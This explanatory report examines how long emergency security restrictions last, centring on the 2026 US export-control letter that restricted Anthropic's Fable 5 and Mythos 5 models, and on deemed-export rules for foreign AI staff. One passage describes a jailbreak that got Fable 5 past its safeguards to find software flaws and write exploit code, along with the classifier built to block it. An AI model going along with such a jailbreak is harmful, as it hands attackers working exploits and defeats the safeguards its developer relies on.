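# How long emergency security restrictions on AI researchers, models and developers last

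## What is an emergency security restriction, and what does it mean for one to last?

An emergency security restriction is a limit on people, technology or companies that a government imposes quickly and justifies by a recent or feared security event. The event may be a war, an attack, a spy case, or the discovery that a new technology can do something dangerous. Governments have responded to such events by registering foreigners, checking the loyalty of scientists, banning the export of particular machines and issuing orders to single firms. In 2025 and 2026 the United States used such measures to limit who could access AI models, where advanced chips could go and how the companies that build the models could operate.

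Officials usually present emergency security restrictions as a response to immediate circumstances, but it is disputed whether the restrictions end when those circumstances do. According to the ratchet thesis, a long-standing claim, government powers grow in each crisis and never fully return to their earlier level. Testing that claim requires a definition of "last", because a law can stay on the books unused for decades, and a government can withdraw an order but get the same result by other means.

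### Whom and what governments restrict

Restrictions on people apply to researchers, students and staff, most often because of their nationality. Instead of barring people, a government can require registration or screening. Registration means telling the state one's identity, activities or holdings and keeping that record current. Screening means checking a person or organisation against set criteria before granting or continuing access.

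Restrictions on technology apply to a thing, such as a chip, a chipmaking machine, a piece of source code, or the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Much of the concern in AI is about frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A frontier model may therefore be an ordinary one two years later.

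A government can also restrict a developer itself rather than a particular product. Earlier in 2026 the US government put Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on a national security blacklist. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) describes this as retaliation for the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

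In practice the targets overlap. An order that names only a model also binds the company that made it, and under American export law it may bar some of the company's engineers from their work.

### Export licences, foreign persons and deemed exports

That last effect follows from the unusual terms of export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. An export licence is permission from BIS for a particular export or other regulated activity. BIS (2024) explained in guidance to industry that whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its end use and its end user. A licence requirement can work as a ban, although it is not formally one. For exports to the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries, BIS reviews applications with a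 presumption of denial.

BIS defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual (roughly, a refugee or someone with asylum). The term also covers foreign governments and companies organised abroad. A scientist who has spent ten years in the United States on temporary visas is still a foreign person, but stops being one on receiving a green card.

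A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* leaves out object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's staff, includes demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways to make a deemed export. If source code needs a licence to be sent to China, an engineer in California also needs a licence to show it to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts under the Commerce rules, while the separate rules for arms count every citizenship the person has ever held.

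Universities have a wide exemption because the licensing requirements don't cover fundamental research, which is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share (BIS, *What is a deemed export?*). An AI company that keeps its methods and weights secret can make little use of this exemption.

### The instruments, from fastest to slowest

An informal request is the quickest way to restrict anything. BIS has a standing form of this, the Project Guardian request, which asks a company or university to watch for a certain customer or product inquiry, refuse or at least suspend the order, and contact the local enforcement office. The request imposes no licence requirement, but it is not entirely voluntary, because BIS treats cooperation as a mitigating factor in any later enforcement case, even one about unrelated conduct. If a company went ahead despite a warning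 it could not explain away, BIS treats that as an aggravating factor. Informal requests now cover AI models too. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that in June 2026 one developer released its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The government can drop a request as easily as it can make one, but there may be no public document, and outsiders may never learn that the request has ended.

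The next kind of restriction is the "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that a named item now needs an export licence. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as one that breaks any other licence requirement. The department can act alone and within days. S&P Global (2026) reported that no other agency reviewed the letter that restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. The department can withdraw a letter just as simply. The government does not publish these letters, and Just Security says they often precede broader public restrictions. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that a company may have to stop selling a product while a competitor that received no letter continues to sell.

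An executive order or proclamation takes longer, though not always by much. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, traces the usual procedure to an order President Kennedy issued in 1962. A draft goes to the president's budget office, then to the attorney general for a check of form and legality, then to the office that publishes federal documents, and finally to the president for signature. Agencies comment along the way, and three drafts are common. The procedure is not enforceable, and presidents in a hurry have skipped it. Richards cites a newspaper report that President Trump signed his first order suspending entry from certain countries, in January 2017, with little or no legal review. An order has legal force only if it rests on the Constitution or on a power Congress has delegated. The same president or any successor can revoke it with another signature.

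An interim final rule is a regulation that takes effect before the public has had a chance to comment on it. Normally an agency publishes a proposal, collects comments and then issues the final text. It may skip the proposal for "good cause", for instance when delay would harm the public, and military and foreign affairs matters are exempt altogether. The rule is called "interim" because the agency says it intends to issue a revised version, but it has no expiry date. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 116 major interim final rules that agencies had issued without a proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. For 64 of them, or 55%, no final rule followed, so an agency's promise to revisit a rule is weak evidence that it will. The figure does not measure how often emergency powers outlast their emergencies,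 since many of the 116 rules dealt with the pandemic and 30 of them ran a single loan programme for small businesses.

Repealing a rule usually takes longer than making one this way. An agency must give notice and take public comment before repealing a final rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, though it can sometimes claim good cause to skip those steps for the repeal too.

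Passing or repealing a statute requires both houses of Congress and, barring a veto override, the president's signature, which makes statutes the slowest instrument to impose and to lift. The exception is that a statute can expire without repeal if it has a sunset clause, a provision that ends a measure on a set date unless someone renews it. Statutes also authorize the faster instruments. Commerce issues its letters and chip rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so when it withdraws a letter it keeps the power to send another.

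### Three measures of durability

Durability has three parts. Time in law runs from the day a measure takes effect to the day it expires or is repealed. Time enforced is the period in which officials apply it, by demanding licences, checking registrations or punishing breaches. The third part is change in scope, meaning whether the measure comes to cover more or fewer people, items and companies. Scope can grow even if the text stays the same. For example, a rule that covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power will cover more models each year as computing gets cheaper.

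The AI Diffusion Rule shows how much these measures of duration can differ. It was a broad policy framework more than a reaction to one scare, but its dates are unusually well documented. It took effect on 13 January 2025 as an interim final rule and required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced AI models. Most of its provisions had a compliance date of 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department, now under a new administration, announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still legally in effect and the department had taken none of the formal steps to remove it, according to GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026.

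The rule was therefore law for 22 months, but its main new licence requirements were never in force. According to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the pause applied only to the newer requirements based on destination. An older requirement, for sales to companies with headquarters in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, stayed in force throughout, and some exporters seem to have missed this.

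Knowing only that the AI Diffusion Rule ended would miss most of what happened, because its replacement both loosened and tightened restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the replacement, which is also an interim final rule. The new rule removed the control on model weights but kept the worldwide reach of an existing rule on foreign-made chips. It added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some American-owned buyers. It also added a licence requirement for chips that will go into data centres providing large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China.

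### How a restriction can end, or fail to

A measure expires when it reaches an end date fixed in advance. Renewal is a decision to extend that date, and a legislature can keep a temporary power in force indefinitely by renewing it every few years. Repeal is a decision to end the measure, whether by a new statute, a new rule, a revoking order or a second letter.

A restriction is dormant when officials no longer enforce it but have not repealed it. This often happens without an announcement, as staff and money move elsewhere. In May 2025, however, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it would not enforce a restriction, and GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

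Conversion is the replacement of a temporary restriction by a permanent or less formal one with a similar effect. The 2022 controls on chips for China are one example. BIS first wrote to individual chip companies, then on 7 October issued a general rule that put licence requirements on many chip exports and related activities. The rule gave no relief to companies that had received letters, and it restricted their competitors too. A restriction can also become less formal, as when an agency drops a licence requirement but the company keeps asking permission by telephone.

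Revival is the return of a measure after repeal or dormancy. Executive orders are especially prone to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives an example from outside security. The first President Bush required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. President Clinton reversed the order in 1993, the second President Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and President Obama reversed Bush's in 2009.

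### An invented register

Suppose thieves steal the weights of a frontier model, and within a month a country passes a law requiring every foreign AI researcher to register. Each must give a name, an employer and a current project, and report any change within ten days. Officials enforce the law for two years. Six thousand people register, and some who file late pay fines. In the second year the ministry extends the duty to doctoral students. Then a new minister moves the staff to other work, and nobody checks compliance for six years. The legislature repeals the law at the end of the eighth year.

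A lawyer would say the register lasted eight years, while a researcher who lived through it would probably say two, because after that nobody asked about it. But the law that repealed the register doesn't mention its records, and the immigration service made its own copy in the second year. In the fifteenth year, an officer handling a citizenship application looks up the applicant and finds a late filing. If the register lasts as long as its records are used, it has lasted fifteen years so far and has no end date.

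The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. If another country had kept a register for three years and fully enforced it throughout, the eight-year register would have lasted far longer in law but been enforced for less time. Neither measure reflects the extension to doctoral students. They also don't cover the data the restriction produced, which should be considered separately.

A control that is in force only briefly can have lasting effects for other reasons too. Six weeks can span a hiring season. A student who takes a place in another country during that time does not come back when the control ends, and a laboratory that has moved its foreign staff off a project may see no reason to move them back. The legal record would not show either change.

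A restriction can stay in law for years with little effect, as the register did for most of its eight years. But an unenforced law is still binding, and careful people comply with it. A month after Commerce stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the former department official Felice Laird said she would advise a company to comply with the rules as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). A university lawyer in the invented country might well have told every new foreign researcher to register during the six years without enforcement. That advice would have been sound, because the ministry could have resumed enforcement at any time with a memo to its staff, and everyone who had not registered would already have been in breach.

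## What happened when the United States restricted two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June. The restriction was legally in force for 18 days. It is unclear whether it really ended then, because Anthropic made promises to the government before the withdrawal, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, held back one of its own models at the government's request.

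### Mythos and the June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The company offered it to selected partners instead of selling it generally, so that they could harden their systems first, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. A law firm's note on Mondaq describes the testers as a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies, along with the US government.

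Models of this kind changed the administration's position. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI on his first day in office, and his officials had resisted new rules for developers. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to help decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. The wait before a public release could be longer, because the 30-day limit applies only to the period before the release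 to partners. An earlier plan allowed for 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, so it is narrower than a promise not to license models, although critics of what followed have treated it as a broken promise. Section 5 preserves any authority that a department already has by law, and Commerce already had its export control powers. A developer could not have enforced the clause anyway, because the order creates no right that anyone can use against the government in court. The Commerce letter ten days later probably did not violate the text of the order, though it went against its spirit.

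### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against requests to find or exploit software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

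Accounts still differ on how serious the jailbreak was, and Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both sides in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said that the method was narrow and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. The company later reported that all eight other models it tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If that is right, the jailbreak offered a foreign intelligence service little that it could not already get from a Chinese model.

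Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others shared its view. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing models, handles such assessments, S&P Global reports. Anthropic has described its tests in some detail, but the government has offered mostly general statements, so outsiders can't check one account against the other.

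The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports, from a copy obtained by Bloomberg, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply, and that the licence requirement applied "until further notice". The requirement had no sunset clause, so it could have stayed in force for years without another decision.

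### Why a rule about foreigners shut off everyone

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS tell a company that a particular export needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this kind of diversion, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). BIS could act quickly because the regulation lets it impose the licence requirement by letter.

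The requirement covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. It also applied inside the United States, because it covered deemed exports. If access to a model counts as a release of technology, Anthropic needed a licence to let a Canadian engineer in San Francisco use Fable 5, or to let its own foreign employees use it, possibly including people it needed to repair the safeguards.

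The rule depended on each user's citizenship and immigration status, which Anthropic had no reliable way to verify in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a foreign student in Boston connects from an American one. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. With criminal penalties possible for a mistake, the company switched off both models worldwide. American citizens lost access too, although export law gives the department no obvious power to cut them off.

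### Doubts about the legal authority

Commerce had sent "is informed" letters about chips before, but this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the authority plausible but thought a lot depended on exactly what the government was controlling.

The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. They stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. A control on the model's outputs would go further. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use certain items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter named the models rather than any outputs, and did not specify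 which controlled items the outputs would help make.

The letter depended on controlling access to the running model, which is the weakest legal ground. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat remote use of software as an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

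The government could answer that access can leak some of the technology, because a rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations still leave object code out of the deemed export rule. It is hard to see why laborious extraction should make a chatbot's answers a controlled release when it doesn't do so for object code. This seems right as a reading of the existing rules, though it is also an argument for changing them.

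The letter also covered more countries than section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence services in a defined set of countries. It restricted every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. The department could argue that anyone might pass the model on, but it would then need to explain why a Canadian law office posed an unacceptable risk of diversion. The letter did not identify the military intelligence uses it was meant to prevent.

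In a letter of 18 June, Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's position in July, that the department's letters imposing restrictions need no sign-off from other departments, may settle the matter for the regulation, but it leaves open the question about the statute, which the members also cited. They also asked what criteria the department would use to lift the requirement, and who would decide.

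Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 to run its platform. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to vacate the order, and signalled that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control statutes and that a model counts as "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from some sanctions. The department withdrew the controls a week after the filing, and no ruling had been reported as of early December 2026. Courts usually dismiss a request to block an order that no longer exists, but a case can continue if the government is free to reissue the order. The main legal question, whether using a model is an export, therefore remains open.

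### How the controls ended

Officials and Anthropic held intense daily talks after the shut-off, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations on an attached list and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

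Fable 5 stayed off the market, although it had more safeguards than the model the department released first. This makes sense if the department was concerned with who would use the models, because officials could check a list of infrastructure operators but not the general public.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement, which tied the decision to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented". Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

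Between the two dates, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks certain requests. The company says it stops the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The classifier is the best evidence that officials lifted the controls because the risk had fallen. But Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, the classifier may have mattered less to the decision than the promises that came with it.

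### What outlasted the 18 days

In the withdrawal letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, and report malicious activity. The agreement to work with the government covered "Mythos, Fable and future models", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, whereas the licence requirement had applied only to the two named products.

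Lutnick also reserved the power to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. They call the result a ceasefire. Their account of the letter includes no end date for the commitments.

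In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and work towards a common industry standard. Not all the cooperation after June resulted from the controls. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both already agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release.

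According to the Mondaq note on the case, Anthropic also changed its privacy policy while the controls were in force to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. This change may matter more than the formal promises. In June the government could not bar foreigners without also cutting off American customers, which made the restriction expensive and gave both sides a reason to end it quickly. A company that knows its users' nationalities could carry out a similar order at much lower cost, so there would be less pressure to lift it.

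The effects also spread to OpenAI, a competitor. On 26 June, the day of the partial release, it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. He did not object to extensive safety testing, but did object to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. There is no public record of an export control letter to OpenAI.

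### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework under the executive order was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finalised it and would discuss it with industry the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

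In early December 2026, the framework was apparently complete, but its text was not public. The executive order required officials to design the framework but not to publish it, so they had no deadline for publication.

In a second, more public arrangement, the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Officials met the signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines apply to how companies monitor their own models, not to how the government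 reviews a model before release, which was the subject of the August framework.

### A targeted measure or informal licensing?

On one reading, this was an emergency restriction that worked as it should. Officials learned of a specific weakness in a new product, restricted that product, loosened the restriction when they could identify safe users, and removed it once the developer had fixed the weakness. Kessler's testimony and Lutnick's statements fit this account. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, allows that the control may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, but also that it may have been misguided or disproportionate. The department also ended the measure outright, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after the department said it would not enforce it.

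The other reading is that the temporary control turned into informal licensing. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank, makes this case at greatest length. He argues that the administration now decides, without authority from Congress, what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. In his view, these steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate in itself, but he objects that, without public rules, the president could block one company's model and let a competitor release its own, even if he or his family had invested in that competitor. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the GPT-5.6 delay that Anthropic was not a special case.

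The delay is some evidence that the June letter wasn't just a continuation of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, but it doesn't rule that out. OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic received a threat of prosecution, and it is unclear whether that difference came from the models, how the companies responded or politics.

The executive order of 2 June included the review period and the trusted partners before Fable 5 came out, so the informal licensing argument is wrong to treat them as a conversion of the control that followed. The control seems instead to have made the voluntary scheme harder to refuse. Kessler came close to saying so in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. He answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the pathway in the order. His answer is stronger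 evidence than anything in OpenAI's conduct, because a company might agree to a short delay for its own reasons, such as goodwill or real worry about misuse.

For now, "voluntary review with a credible threat behind it" fits the record better than "licensing." A licensing authority can refuse, and there is no public case of the government refusing a release outright after June. The one well-documented wait after the June letter was 12 days.

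The best test of whether the officially voluntary review is voluntary in practice would be a developer declining it and releasing a covered model anyway. If the developer faced no consequences, the review would be voluntary in practice. A letter from Commerce within days would show that it was effectively mandatory, unless officials could point to a danger specific to that model. Companies have good reason to avoid this test, so it may never happen.

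Other evidence is easier to get, at least in principle. The dates when each developer submitted its models, received clearance and released them would show whether launches ever go ahead before the government has finished. The text of the framework would show whether officials can extend the 30 days and what happens if a company refuses. The government's test results would show whether Fable 5 was more dangerous in June than models it didn't restrict, which is what the House members asked about. If several unrestricted models could do the same things, reduced risk would be a poor explanation for the withdrawal, and the commitments would be a better one.

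Counting the department's orders is less useful because the count may miss some. The department can still send unpublished letters like the one of 12 June, even though it removed its published control on model weights in November. The June letter became known within hours because millions of people lost a product they were using. A letter about a model still in testing wouldn't disrupt the public in this way, and outsiders might never hear of it.

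## How are AI researchers restricted because of their nationality?

The United States and China restrict people who work at AI companies the most. American export law limits what foreign employees in the United States may learn while there, and the Chinese government limits where its own experts may travel. The American rule is decades old and its text is public, but most of what outsiders know about the Chinese controls comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg and other news organisations.

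### The deemed-export rule inside an AI company

American export law lets AI companies hire foreigners, but a company needs a licence to release controlled technology or source code to them, which is called a deemed export. Buchalter (2026), a law firm, advises employers to determine which technology is controlled, check each foreign worker's citizenship, keep those workers away from restricted material until it's clear whether a licence is needed, and get any licence before giving access. A work visa doesn't remove the need for a licence. Buchalter's *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (2026) warns companies that sponsor the common work visas that routine access at the office can require a licence even if no information leaves the country.

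The difficult step for an AI company is deciding what is controlled. Since November 2026 the Commerce Department's general rules have not controlled model weights as such, so access to them does not ordinarily need a licence. A model's outputs are harder to classify. Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026) explains that a company's internal models are usually more capable and less constrained than the public versions, and can produce controlled information on demand. The clearest case is a test of whether a model can help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. If a foreign tester gets dangerous information out of the model, the company may have exported that information to the tester's country. Khawam and Schnabel think that most employees will never need to see or generate anything controlled.

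Suppose a company in San Francisco asks an engineer to run one of these tests. She is a Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada, and she works in California on a temporary visa. Under its rules, the Commerce Department considers only her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats her as Canadian, and she may not need a licence. The State Department's separate rules for arms also count her Chinese citizenship, and the department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. The company can't always tell in advance which rules will cover the model's answers, so its lawyers would probably tell it to give the test to someone else. If she got a green card, she would no longer be a foreign person and could run the test.

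When the Commerce rules require a licence, the company must apply separately for each person and include a résumé. Officials use it to assess the risk that the technology will be passed on, and they can attach conditions to an approval. The company must keep the employee off the controlled work while it waits for a decision. Some exceptions let companies release certain technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so they are the most likely to face this delay.

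### Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 made this classification unnecessary because it covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in full, whatever an employee wanted to use them for.

*US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals. Cyber Security News (2026) said the restricted group included non-citizen employees, which is slightly too broad because it includes green-card holders.

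The foreign staff regained access to the two models at different times. The letter of 26 June exempted them for Mythos 5 but did not address exemptions for Fable 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes, so for four more days they still needed a licence to use Fable 5. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick expressly lifted the requirement for deemed exports of both models, in a statement quoted by Fox Business.

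Albergotti argued that if the government applied the same rule to every company, frontier models would be unprofitable to develop and perhaps illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. This probably overstates the danger, since the rule requires a licence rather than banning the work, and the department exempted Anthropic's own staff from half of the requirement within two weeks. But the department granted that exemption by letter, without a published standard, so another company could not count on the same treatment.

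Competitors took the letter as a warning. That weekend, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The Information reported his message, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

### The proposal to bar foreign employees

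The industry was worried partly because it had already defeated a similar proposal. The Information reported that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models, and that industry resistance kept the ban out of the executive order of 2 June. Khawam and Schnabel cite the report, which is the only public source for the story and leaves open whether the ban would have exempted permanent residents, citizens of allied countries or existing employees.

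The companies knew about a draft order, so they could lobby against it. Ten days after the president signed the order without the ban, the Commerce Department imposed a similar restriction on one company by letter, which left no time to lobby before it took effect.

Officials have not publicly made a full case for excluding foreign staff, but they have given reasons for related measures. In the June letter, Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. That risk would favor exclusion, because a government can restore an honest engineer's access later but can't recall copied weights. The State Department's policy of denial for Chinese nationals already puts nationality ahead of the individual's record. An administration official also defended the June restriction as a way to gain time. The official told Axios that it would stay until the government's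 national security systems were stronger, possibly within a few weeks, according to The State of AI.

Companies may also be unable to vet people properly. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a California law can prevent employers from checking for foreign influence. The law gives people the right to request a copy of any investigative report an employer buys on them, and Lyons said candidates should not receive counterintelligence assessments. Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California. The problem Lyons describes is at least as good a reason to change the law as to impose a ban, but a government that thinks vetting is impossible will find a ban more attractive.

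These reasons don't justify excluding everyone the June letter covered. Fear of hostile intelligence services is a reason to check some foreign staff carefully, but it is little reason to exclude a British or Canadian engineer with no ties to the countries concerned.

The government's other action against Anthropic in 2026, the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, adds little to the case. A federal judge ruled the designation unlawful on 27 August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's rationale at the time was a four-page memorandum. The reasons the court quotes from it concern the company's contract terms, its conduct in negotiations and its hostility in the press, not the nationality of its staff. The Pentagon filed further declarations after Anthropic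 sued. The Pentagon's own security agency had earlier given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The clearance doesn't mean that anyone checked each foreign engineer, but the agency evidently did not think that employing them disqualified the company.

### Memorandum 11 and the case for vetting

A week before the Anthropic letter, the president had suggested a milder approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in defence and intelligence, gave the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, alongside shared threat intelligence, joint security research and better protection for data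 centres.

The memorandum contains nothing else on vetting. It sets no criteria, does not mention foreign employees in connection with vetting, and does not require companies to accept help or agencies to offer it. It also does not state how long an agency could keep what it learned about an employee. The 120 days ended in early October, but the agencies did not have to publish the partnerships.

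To build on this clause, Khawam and Schnabel propose that every frontier developer whose foreign employees might reach controlled information adopt a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. These plans ordinarily record who opened which file, but an AI company would instead need to log what its staff ask a model and what it answers, because the controlled information may not exist until someone asks for it.

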